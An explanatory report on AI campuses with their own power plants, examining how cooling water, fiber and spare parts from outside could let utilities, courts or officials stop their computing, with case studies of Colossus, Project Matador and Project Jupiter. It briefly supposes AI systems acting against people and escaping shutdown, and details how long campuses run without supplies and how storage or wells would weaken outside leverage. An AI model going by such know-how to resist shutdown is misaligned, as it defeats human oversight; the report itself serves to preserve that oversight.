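# What AI campuses with their own power plants still depend on: cooling, fiber and replacement parts

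## What a campus with its own power still needs from outside

An AI data center is a building full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Developers now put several of these buildings on one site, called a campus, with shared power and cooling. The biggest campuses draw about a gigawatt (GW) of electricity, roughly a tenth of what New York City uses. Most data centers buy their electricity from the public grid, which also serves homes and factories. Since 2024, though, more and more developers have built their own power plants on site, mostly running on natural gas.

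Developers build their own power plants so their campuses can start running sooner. In Virginia's main cluster of data centers, the wait for a grid connection can reach seven years, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the research firm Cleanview. A gigawatt of AI computing can bring in $10 billion to $12 billion a year, so waiting a few years costs far more than an inefficient power plant does.

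The change also matters to people who worry about losing control of AI. If AI systems acted against the people around them and the operators could not or would not shut them down, one blunt remedy would be to cut the electricity. Someone at a utility could do that without entering the building or touching the software.

Texas already has a roughly similar law. Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, disconnect users of more than 75 megawatts (MW) when the grid is under stress. Thomas calls it a "kill switch" law, but its purpose is to protect other customers from blackouts, not to stop dangerous AI. Troutman's *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a law firm's guide to the subject, explains that ERCOT can order a large user either to reduce its load or to switch to its own backup generators. Both relieve the grid equally, but switching to generators lets the computing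 continue.

Cutting the grid connection to an ordinary campus would probably shut it down, but not immediately. *Dark Gigawatts*, a briefing from the infrastructure risk firm Occam Edge, reports that nearly every large campus has backup generators. Manufacturers typically rate those generators for a limited number of hours because they assume the grid will come back. A campus whose own plant carries the whole load around the clock has no such limit. Cutting its grid connection, if it has one, would not shut it down, so anyone who wanted to stop it from outside would have to withhold something else it needs.

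### Off-grid and behind-the-meter

*Behind-the-meter generation* means power plants on the customer's side of the utility meter, which sits where the site's wires meet the grid's. These plants serve the site directly, whether or not it also has a grid connection. An *off-grid campus* is a group of data centers that can run without electricity from the public grid.

*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) criticizes the industry's loose use of these words and reserves "off-grid" for sites with no working grid connection. But the looser sense is more useful for discussing who can stop the computing, because a campus that can run without its grid connection is as hard to switch off as one that never had a connection.

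The size of the plant affects whether a campus can run without the grid. Holbrook and colleagues describe several arrangements for a data center that needs 1,000 MW. In one, the site generates 250 MW and imports the other 750 MW, so it would lose three quarters of its power if the grid connection were cut. In another, the site has 1,200 MW of its own generation and may import at most 250 MW. Its computers can run at full load without the connection. Both sites have behind-the-meter generation, but only the one with 1,200 MW is an off-grid campus.

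This is much of the reason published counts differ so widely. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* compared two of them in July 2026. Cleanview included any data center with plans for behind-the-meter generation and found 59, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW. Occam Edge included only campuses where on-site power was the primary supply, leaving out plants that serve purely as backup, and found 12 projects with about 10.6 GW.

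Most of these projects are not yet running. Of Cleanview's 59 projects, 33 had only been announced or were in early planning, 16 had permits, six had generation under construction, and four were operating. Those four totaled about 2 GW, three quarters of it at Colossus 1 and 2, the campuses Elon Musk's xAI built outside Memphis. Occam Edge also notes that most of its 12 projects have yet to start up.

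The February edition of Cleanview's survey, *Bypassing the Grid*, listed 46 data centers totaling 56 GW. By October 21, the announced total had passed 100 GW (Thomas, 2026, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own Power Plants*). Operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. That works out to a little under 4 GW operating and somewhat more than 4 GW under construction.

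Other analysts give similar figures for the capacity running now but disagree about how much will be built. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported 2 GW operating worldwide in March and plans for 114 GW. Holbrook and colleagues, who track binding equipment orders rather than announcements, counted 75 GW on order in September and expected about 3 GW of American computing capacity to run on behind-the-meter power by the end of the year. The energy analytics firm Enverus is much more cautious. It expects behind-the-meter plants to serve 22.5 GW of new American data center demand from 2026 through 2030, according to Haubert's *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (2026), which would still be about 36% of all the data center capacity the country adds in those years.

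Few AI campuses are off-grid today, but they include some of the largest in the world. Many may not stay off-grid. Colossus 1 started on mobile gas turbines and now has a grid connection, and many developers regard their generators as a temporary supply until they can connect to the grid. After that, the generators might stay as backup or move to another site. A campus can remain independent if it keeps a full-sized plant in working order, but selling the turbines would leave it dependent on the grid.

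### Setting the power plant aside

A campus with its own power plant still needs fuel and maintenance from outside. In July 2026, for example, New Mexico's land commissioner again rejected part of a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle plans to run for OpenAI.

Only 0.6 mile of the planned 17-mile gas pipeline to Oracle's Project Jupiter campus would cross state land (New Mexico State Land Office, *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request*, 2026). Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard refused permission for that stretch in March and denied the appeal on July 14, citing greenhouse gas emissions and the strain on the state's water. A month later, the pipeline company moved its target date for delivering gas from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027 (Stan, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, 2026). In October, Oracle proposed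 connecting the campus to the local utility, El Paso Electric, so it may not stay off the grid permanently (Salas, *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement*, 2026).

Upkeep is also a weak point. Occam Edge calculates that on a site with 41 turbines, ordinary breakdowns would leave one or two out of service at any given time, not counting planned maintenance. Axios reports that the gas turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours that same July, and the site fell back on diesel.

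Even so, we assume from here on that the generators never stop. This assumption favors the campus, so if outsiders have leverage over a site with perfect power, they also have it over a real one, where they could target the gas supply as well.

### One processor's worth of computing

Most AI models now train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were designed to draw images but also suit the arithmetic of AI. A *server* (also called a node) is a machine that holds several GPUs, typically eight, and a rack holds a stack of servers. A traditional rack draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, while AI racks now need 50 to 100, according to Troutman. The AI company Anthropic, a customer of Colossus 1 and 2, pays fees tied to roughly 325,000 GPUs there, according to Occam Edge.

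A GPU does one of two jobs. In *training*, thousands of GPUs together process enormous amounts of data and adjust a model until it performs well. In *inference*, a GPU runs the finished model to answer requests, such as a question someone types. The two jobs need different things from outside the campus.

The campus's own plant powers the GPUs. If a turbine trips, on-site equipment covers the gap in stages, without outside help. Occam Edge lists capacitors in the servers that respond within milliseconds, batteries in the building that take over in under a second, larger batteries at the plant that follow within seconds, and spare turbines that pick up the load over minutes.

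Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which must be removed as fast as it is produced. Liquid or air carries the heat away from the chips, and pumps and fans move it outdoors. Some campuses release it by evaporating water (*evaporative cooling*), which they must keep replacing. Others circulate the same liquid through sealed pipes (*closed-loop cooling*), which they fill once and rarely top up. Many also use *chillers*, refrigeration machines that cool the water on its way to the computers. The campus can power all of this equipment itself, but it still needs water and pumps from outside.

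A campus also needs cables to carry data in and out. Inference requires a constant connection because every request and answer travels over them. If the cables are cut, the GPUs still work but can't serve anyone outside. A training job can in principle run with hardly any outside contact once the data is on site, unless the developer has spread it over several distant campuses. Those campuses must keep exchanging results over *long-haul fiber*, the optical cable that runs between cities.

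Finally, GPUs wear out, and so do their memory, power supplies and cables. Technicians replace broken parts with spares, which come from factories that may be on another continent. People do all of this work at present, and there is disagreement about whether AI systems could someday do it with no humans alive, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI.

### Four questions about any supply

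*Leverage* here means the ability of people outside a campus to stop or shrink its computing by withholding something it needs. Not everything a campus needs gives outsiders leverage over it. A data center needs a roof, for example, but nobody will stop its computing by refusing to sell it one.

The *time to stop* is how long computing continues after the supply ends. For an ordinary campus that loses the grid, it is as long as the backup generators can run.

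Losing an outside connection may stop only part of a campus's computing. A site that imports 750 of its 1,000 MW would lose most of its computing if those imports were cut off, but the remaining 250 MW might be enough to run whatever the cutoff was meant to prevent. A severed fiber cable could stop all of a campus's inference for outside users without affecting a training job.

Whether someone can hold up a campus by withholding a supply depends partly on who controls that supply. In New Mexico, control of 0.6 mile of land was enough for one elected official to hold up a 2.5 GW campus. When many competing firms sell the same item, the campus can still get it if one refuses. Formal control also matters little if the people who have it would never use it, or would find out too late that they should.

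A campus depends less on an outside supply if it can store or replace it. Storage lets the campus run longer after the supply is cut off, so a site with a month's water in a pond is in a much stronger position than one that needs fresh water every hour. A substitute can entirely remove the leverage that comes from controlling the supply. Even pipeline gas has a partial substitute, since some power suppliers truck compressed gas to a site while the pipeline is waiting for permits, as Holbrook and colleagues describe.

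### Minutes or years

How long a campus can keep running without something it depends on ranges from minutes for cooling to months or years for spare parts. A rack that draws 100 kilowatts gives off 100 kilowatts of heat, so if the coolant stops moving, the servers must shut down within minutes or overheat. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which has its own gas turbines, reportedly went offline for days at a time after trouble with power and cooling equipment. If GPU deliveries ended, the installed GPUs would keep working, and the campus would lose capacity over months and years as parts failed and spares ran out.

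AI's dependence on people gives them both fast and slow leverage, which have different uses. Fast leverage could interrupt an AI system that is doing harm right now. Slow leverage could not do that, but it could limit how long a group of machines lasts without human cooperation. That limit might give an AI system, or a company, a reason not to break with the people who supply it.

Leverage that works slowly, such as withholding replacement parts, is also harder to maintain. When deliveries stop, the operator has months to buy parts elsewhere, take them from idle servers or run the remaining chips less hard, and suppliers have to keep refusing sales throughout, at some cost to themselves. Cutting off cooling water works faster, and one person closing a valve might be enough, if that person learns in time that there is a reason to close it and the campus has no water tank of its own.

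## Cooling water bought from a city: Colossus in Memphis and Project Matador in Amarillo

Colossus, the pair of campuses that xAI built in the Memphis area, buys its cooling water from the city's utility. (SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI.) Project Matador, a much bigger campus that the startup Fermi America wants to build outside Amarillo, Texas, has a contract to buy water from that city. Either city could cut off the water. The effect on the computers would depend on how much of their heat leaves as water vapor.

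### How evaporation carries heat away

Pumps push the warm liquid from the chips to a heat exchanger, where its heat passes through a metal wall into a second stream of water. That stream runs to an outdoor cooling tower, where nozzles spray it over stacked plastic sheets while a fan pulls outside air up between them. A little of the water evaporates, which takes a lot of energy from the water left behind. The remaining water falls into a basin several degrees cooler and returns to the heat exchanger.

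Nearly all of a data center's electricity turns into heat, so a campus drawing one gigawatt produces about 24 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat a day. Evaporating a liter of water in a cooling tower removes a little under 0.68 kWh. A campus that relied on evaporation alone would therefore lose about 35.5 million liters (9.4 million gallons) of water a day for every gigawatt it drew.

It would have to buy more than that, because evaporation leaves minerals behind in the remaining water. They would eventually coat the equipment, so operators drain some of the water and replace it with fresh water. If they let the minerals reach four times their original concentration, they drain one gallon for every three that evaporate. At that rate, a gigawatt needs about 12.5 million gallons a day.

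A nuclear plant offers a rough check on these figures. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia have a permit for up to 43,000 gallons of water a minute, or 62 million gallons a day, according to *First-of-a-kind cooling plan at Fermi Nuclear Project* (Wamsted, 2026). Reactors of this kind turn about a third of their heat into electricity and shed the rest, which is about 4.5 GW for the pair. At 12.5 million gallons a day per gigawatt, they would need about 56 million gallons a day. The permitted amount is somewhat higher, as expected, because it is a maximum.

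Developers accept this water use because evaporation removes more heat than blowing air over a radiator does, so the equipment can be smaller and cheaper. The main alternative is a *dry cooler*, a radiator with fans that uses no water but works less well as the weather gets hotter. Some designs combine the two and use water only on hot days.

### Colossus and the Memphis aquifer

When xAI chose Memphis in 2024, it asked for about 1 million gallons of water a day. The request has since grown to as much as 3.7 million gallons a day for the original data center and a second one a few miles away, according to *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* (Wittenberg and Willson, 2026). Evaporating all of that water would remove about 0.39 GW of heat. The two sites had a combined capacity of roughly 1.5 GW in mid-2026, so unless the computers were drawing far less than that, most of their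 heat must leave some other way, presumably through dry cooling equipment.

Colossus's water comes from the Memphis Sand Aquifer, the city's only source of drinking water. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the municipal utility, pumps and sells it. Colossus could in principle have had its own well, but it doesn't because of an earlier dispute over pollution.

In 2016 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, planned to drill wells for a new gas plant close to its old coal ash ponds, which contain arsenic. A thick layer of clay separates the aquifer from dirty water near the surface, but heavy pumping can pull pollution through nearby gaps in the clay. A 2023 study counted six breaches and 36 suspected ones. Residents organized against the wells, and by 2019 they had pushed TVA into buying its water from MLGW instead. Sarah Houston, who runs the local group Protect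 Our Aquifer, told Wittenberg and Willson that officials warned xAI to expect the same fight if it drilled. xAI agreed to buy from MLGW, which left the utility in control of the supply.

Colossus was supposed to rely on purchased city water only temporarily. Officials had suggested that xAI build a plant next door to clean city wastewater for cooling, and the company agreed. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* describes a facility that would take up to 13.5 million gallons a day of treated sewage from the city's Maxson wastewater plant, clean it further and pipe it to xAI, TVA's gas plant and a Nucor steel mill.

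Construction began in October 2025, and xAI expected to switch over in fall 2026, but it stopped work in April 2026. Musk posted that the company first needed to finish its second data center and make it "extremely stable." Doug McGowen, the head of MLGW, pointed to the cost, which the utility had estimated at $200 million from the start and xAI had hoped to hold to $80 million.

The company has since promised to resume construction by the first quarter of 2027, Wastewater Digest reports, but the original engineering team has left the project and must be replaced. The publication still gives the cost as $80 million and the capacity as 13 million gallons a day. Because the plant is unfinished, Colossus does not cool its computers with recycled wastewater, contrary to some published descriptions.

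A finished recycling plant would give the first site a second source of water, so closing the MLGW pipe would no longer be enough to cut off its supply. The site would still depend on Memphis, because the sewage comes from a city plant and the state permit requires a contract with the city. The second data center isn't due to receive any recycled water, so it would continue to use water from the aquifer.

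Memphis's response to the stalled plant also suggests how hard the city is willing to push. Mayor Paul Young said publicly that promises to the community were "not optional," but his office conceded that the city couldn't make xAI build anything. The city had kept a right to buy back the land if the project made no progress, but that right ended once construction began. Wittenberg and Willson describe repeated conversations between the city and the company but mention no threat to restrict the water that Colossus was using in the meantime.

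### What Amarillo agreed to sell

Matador would sit outside Amarillo's city limits, so the city has no say over land sales or development there, according to its page about the project. The city's main leverage over the campus is water. The council approved a 20-year contract in October 2025, and the *Water Supply Agreement* with Fermi caps deliveries at 2.5 million gallons a day. Fermi pays twice what a similar customer inside the city pays.

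Fermi America (2025) announced the deal as the "First GW of Water." Evaporating the 2.5 million gallons a day that the city has agreed to sell could remove about 0.27 GW of heat, or about 0.2 GW if some of the water is drained to limit mineral buildup. At the time, the company planned 11 GW of generation, and it has since raised that to as much as 17 GW. Removing 11 GW of heat by evaporation would take about 103 million gallons a day, about 40 times the agreed amount.

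More water may come later. The City of Amarillo's *Non-Binding Memorandum of Understanding* with Fermi outlines a supply of up to 10 million gallons a day in three phases, which could remove roughly 1.1 GW of heat by evaporation. Either side can withdraw for any reason. The city's *Letter of Intent* (2025) says the city could deliver 2.5 million gallons a day once a pipeline exists, and 5.5 million if the developer pays to expand the system.

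So if Fermi builds anything like the campus it describes, it will have to release nearly all of the heat directly into the air. The company seems to know this. It first told federal regulators that its four planned reactors would use air cooling, and in December 2025 it signed a preliminary agreement to design cooling towers that use both air and water. Wamsted points out that every large American reactor has used water cooling, and that the reactor's approved design doesn't cover other methods. We're setting the power plants aside, but any water they used would come out of the same 2.5 million gallons unless Fermi found another source.

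The contract also requires Fermi to drill two wells in the city's Carson County Well Field, connect them, and supply a backup generator for the pumping stations. Fermi pays for the wells but must hand everything over to the city when the work is finished. The deadline is January 2027, and if Fermi misses it, the city has no duty to supply the campus.

Fermi has had setbacks this year that could make its deadline harder to meet. By July 2026 it had completed no power projects, its chief executive, Toby Neugebauer, had lost his job, and its chief financial officer had resigned. Neugebauer, whom the water contract still names as the contact for notices, then fought the company for control. In October his co-founder, the former Texas governor Rick Perry, lost his seat on the board, as Goldenstein (2026) reported in *Rick Perry booted from board of Fermi data center he created*. The project is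 still going through federal licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Project Matador Nuclear Units 1-4; Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) was open for comment until November 23, and Fermi now hopes to start the first reactor in 2033, a year later than it first said.

### When the city may cut deliveries

Once Fermi has handed over the wells, Amarillo can end its contract to sell water to the campus only if Fermi commits a "material default," meaning a serious breach. Even then, the termination has no effect while Fermi is working in good faith to fix the problem, provided it succeeds within 180 days. A late payment only accrues interest. Nothing in the contract lets the city stop deliveries because of what the computers are doing.

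The state or federal government could act sooner. The contract excuses either side from obligations it can't meet because of events outside its control, including government orders "of any kind" from Washington or the State of Texas. If either government ordered Amarillo to shut off the water, the city could comply without breaching the contract for as long as the order lasted. The clause doesn't authorize such an order, so the authority would have to come from another law.

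The city can act on its own only in response to drought. Whenever Amarillo restricts water use in the city, Fermi must apply equal restrictions, and the city can sue if it doesn't. The restrictions follow the five stages of the City of Amarillo's *Drought Contingency Plan*. The table gives the triggers and responses from the 2014 version. The council adopted a revised plan in 2024, with the same reservoir and demand triggers for Stage 1.

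| Stage | Reservoir falls to about | Or demand reaches this share of production capability for five days | Target cut in use | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 5% | Voluntary schedule for watering lawns |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 10% | Mandatory schedule |
| 3 | 40% | 85% | 15% | Director of Utilities may ban nonessential uses |
| 4 | 30% | 90% | 25% | Ban on nonessential watering; director prepares to ration large users |
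| 5 | 20% | 95% | None given | Mayor may order rationing of large users |

The early stages would hardly affect a data center. They deal mostly with lawns, car washing and swimming pools, and the 2014 plan's list of nonessential uses doesn't include industrial cooling. In Stage 4, industrial customers have to start their own drought plans, which must be at least consistent with the city's. Mandatory cuts to their water deliveries begin only in Stage 5.

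Those cuts are proportional. The Director of Utilities gives each large user a monthly allowance based on its average use in that month over the previous five years. A new campus would have no history, so the director would have to set its allowance another way, and Fermi could appeal that figure to the council. The plan also lists users who get preference when water is short, including hospitals, schools, refineries and a dairy processing plant. Data centers aren't on the list, although Fermi might try to argue that its campus counts as a "communications originating station," a category that is listed.

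The mayor can declare a Stage 5 emergency before the reservoir falls to 20% if the mayor judges that any event threatens a catastrophic water shortage. The declaration lasts until the next council meeting or for seven days, whichever is shorter, and the council can then extend it by majority vote. This is probably the fastest lawful way for anyone in Amarillo to reduce Matador's water. But the power is meant for water shortages, so a mayor worried about a dangerous AI system would have to present the problem as a shortage, and Fermi would presumably challenge the declaration in court within the week.

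Amarillo entered Stage 1 of its drought contingency plan on August 17, 2026, when the reservoir reached 60% of capacity, according to the city's *Reservoir Level Prompts Stage 1 of Drought Contingency Plan* (2026). It was last in Stage 1 in July 2022, for a week. The reservoir holds only water bought from a regional authority, while Fermi's water would normally come from the Carson County wells. A low reservoir could therefore trigger restrictions on Fermi even if the wells supplying it were working normally.

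### How long the computers would run

A utility employee could shut off the water in minutes by closing a valve, much faster than a lawyer could. Amarillo will own the wells, the pumps and the line as far as Fermi's meter, and MLGW runs the system that supplies Colossus.

The computers would keep running for a while after that. A tower that cools its water by 10°C evaporates only about 1.7% of it on each pass. If the water took ten minutes to go around and the pumps could work until half of it was gone, the tower would last almost five hours with no fresh water and no draining. Any storage tank would add to that. Once the water ran out, the servers that relied on it would soon have to stop.

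It is harder to estimate how many servers that would be. If Colossus sheds a quarter of its heat by evaporation and the rest through dry equipment, it might lose about a quarter of its computing without the water. The loss could be larger if some buildings depend entirely on evaporation, and almost nothing on a cold day, when dry coolers have spare capacity. The operator could also choose which jobs to stop, so halting one particular AI system would require cutting enough cooling that the operator had nowhere left to run it.

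At Matador, the contracted water is such a small part of what 11 GW would need that a cutoff couldn't affect the finished campus much. It could affect the first few hundred megawatts more if Fermi cools those by evaporation. A campus with dry coolers still needs some water for staff, fire protection and topping up pipes, but trucks could bring it.

Trucks couldn't easily replace the whole supply, and police could stop them at the gate. A tanker holds about 6,000 gallons, so supplying 2.5 million gallons a day would take more than 400 deliveries, or one every three and a half minutes around the clock.

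Wells would be a better substitute. Fermi America told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that its 99-year lease of about 5,855 acres from the Texas Tech University System includes access to water. If that covers pumping enough groundwater, Fermi could drill wells outside the city's control. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas company plans massive power plants to fuel intelligence campus* describes other sources Fermi has considered, including salty groundwater, city wastewater, and treated groundwater from the cleanup of Pantex, the nuclear weapons plant next door. Using the Pantex water would make Fermi depend on the federal government instead of the city. The federal government already has some say over Fermi's pipes. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Fermi America Secondary Water Main Project* covers a three-foot-wide main that would cross about 15,000 feet of federal land. A pipe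 that wide can carry roughly 20 million gallons a day, far more than Fermi has bought so far.

The simplest defense is a pond that holds a month's supply of water. At 2.5 million gallons a day, that is 75 million gallons, which would fill a pond 10 feet deep covering 23 acres, less than half a percent of the land Fermi leases. The pond would need to be somewhat larger in practice because water evaporates quickly in the Texas Panhandle. Filling it from the city's pipe would take about a month if Fermi did it before switching on the computers. If the campus was already using 2 million gallons a day, only half a million gallons a day would be left for the pond, and filling it would take at least five months.

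## Cooling with water that is filled once: Project Jupiter in New Mexico

Oracle expects to fill each data center building at Project Jupiter, its campus in southern New Mexico, once with 2.5 million gallons of water. Amarillo has agreed to sell Project Matador up to that much every day. Because Jupiter's water stays in the pipes after the first fill, Oracle would need very little more from its supplier if the two had a dispute.

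Project Jupiter is under construction at Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County, about two miles north of the Mexican border. Its main site covers 1,400 acres of desert and will hold four data center buildings. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The research group projects that by late 2028 the campus will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s, an Nvidia GPU released in 2022.

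The electricity is to come from up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which make power from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Oracle (2026) announced them in April as a replacement for gas turbines and diesel generators. Writing for Oracle, Robin (2026) explained in *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan* that the design has one small grid connection, for the offices, for testing equipment and for limited backup.

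Oracle's figures for water use are forecasts, because none of this is running yet. Work on the power plant hadn't started in October because the developers were waiting for an air quality permit (Gentin (2026), in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). In November, the state and the developers asked to delay the public hearing on that permit, and the buildings already standing had no power (Gentin (2026), in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

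### From the chip to the outside air

Pumps push cool liquid through sealed pipes into the servers. A metal plate sits on each processor, and the liquid picks up the chip's heat as it runs through narrow channels in the plate. Engineers call this *direct-to-chip* cooling. Older systems chill the air in the room and blow it over the servers, which takes more energy because air carries much less heat than the same volume of liquid.

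The warm liquid then flows to heat exchangers and outdoor coils, where fans blow air across the metal to carry the heat away. The liquid then goes back to the chips. Grizzel (2026), in *Closed-loop cooling in Oracle AI data centers*, compares this to a car's cooling system, in which coolant moves heat from the engine to the radiator without being used up.

A closed loop sheds all of its heat by warming air, unlike an evaporative tower. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 160 times as much heat as warming a kilogram of air by 15°C, so a closed loop has to move a large amount of air.

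### What each water figure counts

*Project Jupiter's Water Use* (Pitcock, 2026), published in August, is Oracle's fullest account of its plans. Water for cooling and for the fuel cells would come from a nearby sod farm's wells, and the kitchens and restrooms would use public drinking water. The table also includes a much larger figure for the gas-fired power plants that Oracle has since dropped.

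| Amount | What it counts | Kind of water |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million gallons per building, once | Filling the cooling loops | Well water |
| 0 to 1,000 gallons a year | Topping up the cooling loops | Well water |
| 960,000 gallons, once | Starting the fuel cells | Well water |
| About 167,000 gallons a year | Maintaining the fuel cells | Well water |
| 20,000 gallons a day on average, 60,000 at most | Kitchens and restrooms | Drinking water |
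| Nearly 1 million gallons a day | The abandoned gas-fired power plants | Well water |

The four buildings need a total of 10 million gallons for the first fill, which Oracle plans to spread over two to three years, according to *The Facts About Project Jupiter's Water Usage* (Robin, 2026). After that, cooling and fuel cells together would use about 460 gallons a day, roughly as much as two American households.

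Oracle hasn't been consistent about whether the 1,000 gallons a year covers one building or all four. Its August total implies all four, but a spokesman told the local journalist Haussamen that the four buildings would need up to 4,000 gallons. Either way, one tanker truck could deliver more than a year's supply.

The figures of 20,000 and 60,000 gallons a day come from the developers' agreements with Doña Ana County. They are much larger than Oracle's figure for cooling because they cover different uses of water. The Border Chronicle's *As AI Data Centers Target the Water-Scarce Borderlands* puts the campus's use after the first fill at 7.5 million gallons a year, or about 20,500 gallons a day. This is probably the 20,000-gallon office allowance expressed as a yearly total.

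### Ten hours of evaporation

If Jupiter's computers used all 2.45 GW and the campus cooled them entirely by evaporation, it would lose about 23 million gallons of water a day. At that rate, the water from all four initial fills would last a little over ten hours.

That comparison overstates the heat somewhat, because some of the fuel cells are spares. In October, Oracle proposed a legal cap on the fuel cells' output that would cut projected emissions by about 35% and leave the planned computing capacity unchanged (Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*). If emissions are proportional to output, the campus needs only about 1.6 GW. Evaporative cooling would then use 15 million gallons a day, and the four fills would last 16 hours.

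Grizzel cites an estimate from the Uptime Institute, a data center research firm, that evaporative cooling can use millions of gallons of water a year for each megawatt of computing. The calculation in this report gives about 3.4 million gallons, which is consistent with that estimate.

### Why residents distrust the numbers

County commissioners voted for the tax agreements on September 19, 2025. Haussamen (2025) reported that the leases required the developers to use a closed-loop system and limited them to an average of 20,000 gallons of water a day, with a cap of 60,000. But the commissioners had let their chairman finalize the text after the vote. By the time he signed it, the agreement had grown from 359 pages to 1,583, and the limit applied only to "potable" (drinkable) water (Haussamen, 2026).

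In April 2026, the state engineer's office, which regulates groundwater, said that Jupiter's two planned gas-fired power plants needed nearly a million gallons a day. Two commissioners insisted that the 20,000-gallon limit covered the whole campus, including the power plants. Oracle replied that it covered only drinking water. The developers' website still gave the limit without specifying potable water.

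The evidence for the million gallons is thin. A lawyer for the project mentioned the figure to the state engineer's general counsel in what the state engineer's office called "an informal conversation," and the office neither requested nor received any documents. But Oracle didn't deny the figure when Haussamen asked about it, and it confirmed that the power plants would use well water, which the developers hadn't disclosed when the county was considering the deal.

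Less than three weeks later, Oracle announced the fuel cells. They removed the campus's only large daily need for water, since the plan had always been to cool the computers with a closed loop. Commissioner Manuel Sanchez, who had complained about the developers' silence, said he felt "back on better footing." Susana Chaparro, the only commissioner who had voted against the tax breaks, was relieved but unsure whether to trust the new plan, and she again asked for a binding limit on well water.

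Other critics are more worried about the aquifer. The sod farm is allowed to pump about 2,400 acre-feet (roughly 780 million gallons) a year. Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, points out that the farm hasn't been using its full allotment. He asked whether the rest exists or is "just water on paper" (Michigan Public's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*). A water engineer at New Mexico State University told the same reporter that groundwater in the region is falling by more than a foot or two a year.

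Oracle answers that the well water is unfit for drinking, that the project drills no new wells of its own for cooling, and that the farm's total pumping, including what it sells to Jupiter, remains below historical levels (Pitcock (2026), in *Project Jupiter Water Facts*). It has also promised a public dashboard, checked by an outside party, that will show water use once the site is running.

Oracle's account of the cooling is believable. The first fill is about 1.3% of what the farm may pump in a year, and a sealed loop should lose little water. *Project Jupiter Water Usage*, by STACK Infrastructure, one of Jupiter's developers, cites a similar system that the company has run in Hillsboro, Oregon, since 2022, though Oregon is cooler. The critics have better grounds for doubting Oracle's promises about total water use, since the county has no clear power to limit use of the well water.

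### When a court stopped the water

Building the campus takes far more water than filling its cooling loops. Between April and August 2026, the farm's owner pumped more than 103 million gallons from a new well drilled to supply the construction, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Supreme Court Asked to Stop Illegal Water Use* (2026). That is over ten times the 10 million gallons needed to fill the loops in the four buildings. The center argued that the state engineer had approved the well without the public notice and hearing that the law requires.

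On August 23, the court suspended the approval and ordered water use at the construction site to stop immediately (Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Supreme Court Pauses Illegal Water Use for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026)). The state's attorney general backed the petition (Lopez's *New Mexico DOJ files support for Project Jupiter permit petitions* (2026)). In mid-September, the court rejected the petition and a second challenge to the project (KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026)), which restored the site's access to groundwater after less than four weeks.

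On November 19 the group sued the state engineer again, this time over the approval of hundreds of millions of gallons of water for construction (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges New Mexico’s OK of Water for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026)).

Outsiders can withhold water from Jupiter, and did for a few weeks, but no computers were running there yet. If a court cut off the wells again before Oracle had filled the loops, Oracle could look for another seller. Grizzel describes tankers delivering the first fill at Oracle's closed-loop sites. At 6,000 gallons a load, 10 million gallons would take about 1,700 deliveries, or roughly two a day over the two to three years Oracle has allowed.

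### What the closed loop costs

Saving water takes more machinery and more electricity. Jupiter's fans would have to move more than 100 metric tons of air every second to remove 1.6 GW of heat, if the air warms by 15°C. If each dry cooler could remove one megawatt, the campus would need about 1,600 of them, each with its own fans and motors.

Heat is also a problem, because a dry cooler can't cool liquid below the temperature of the outside air. The evaporative towers that Oracle has decided against can do this, and they work especially well in a desert, where dry air takes up vapor easily. On a 40°C afternoon with 10% humidity, a tower could in principle cool its water to around 20°C, while a dry cooler would return liquid at somewhat above 40°C.

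Some recent AI servers accept liquid at about 45°C, so fans alone may cool it enough on such an afternoon. Servers that need cooler liquid also need chillers. A chiller that moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity would draw 25 MW to move 100 MW of heat. At an off-grid campus, that power has to come from the site's own plant, so the operator must either build spare capacity or run fewer servers on the hottest days.

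### After the first fill

Once the loops are full, cutting off the well water would barely affect the computers. Even if Oracle's estimate for topping up the loops were a hundred times too low, and each building lost 100,000 gallons a year, the campus would need only about 67 tanker loads a year, a little more than one a week. A modest tank on site could hold months of supply.

A large leak is the main exception. If a main pipe burst or technicians had to drain a loop to repair it, the building would need a lot of liquid at once. Someone who controlled the wells could then delay the building's return to service. Oracle could reduce that risk by storing spare coolant or dividing the pipes into sections that valves can isolate.

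Cutting off the drinking water would cause more trouble for the staff than for the servers. Replacing 20,000 gallons a day would take three or four tanker loads, and the staff could manage with less by using bottled water and portable toilets.

The liquid needs maintenance because, over time, metal corrodes, bacteria grow and particles collect in the narrow channels above the chips. Technicians test the liquid, change filters and add chemicals that slow corrosion and kill bacteria. A campus that couldn't get new filters and chemicals would probably run for months before its cooling got worse, and it could keep a large stock because the quantities are small compared with the volume of water.

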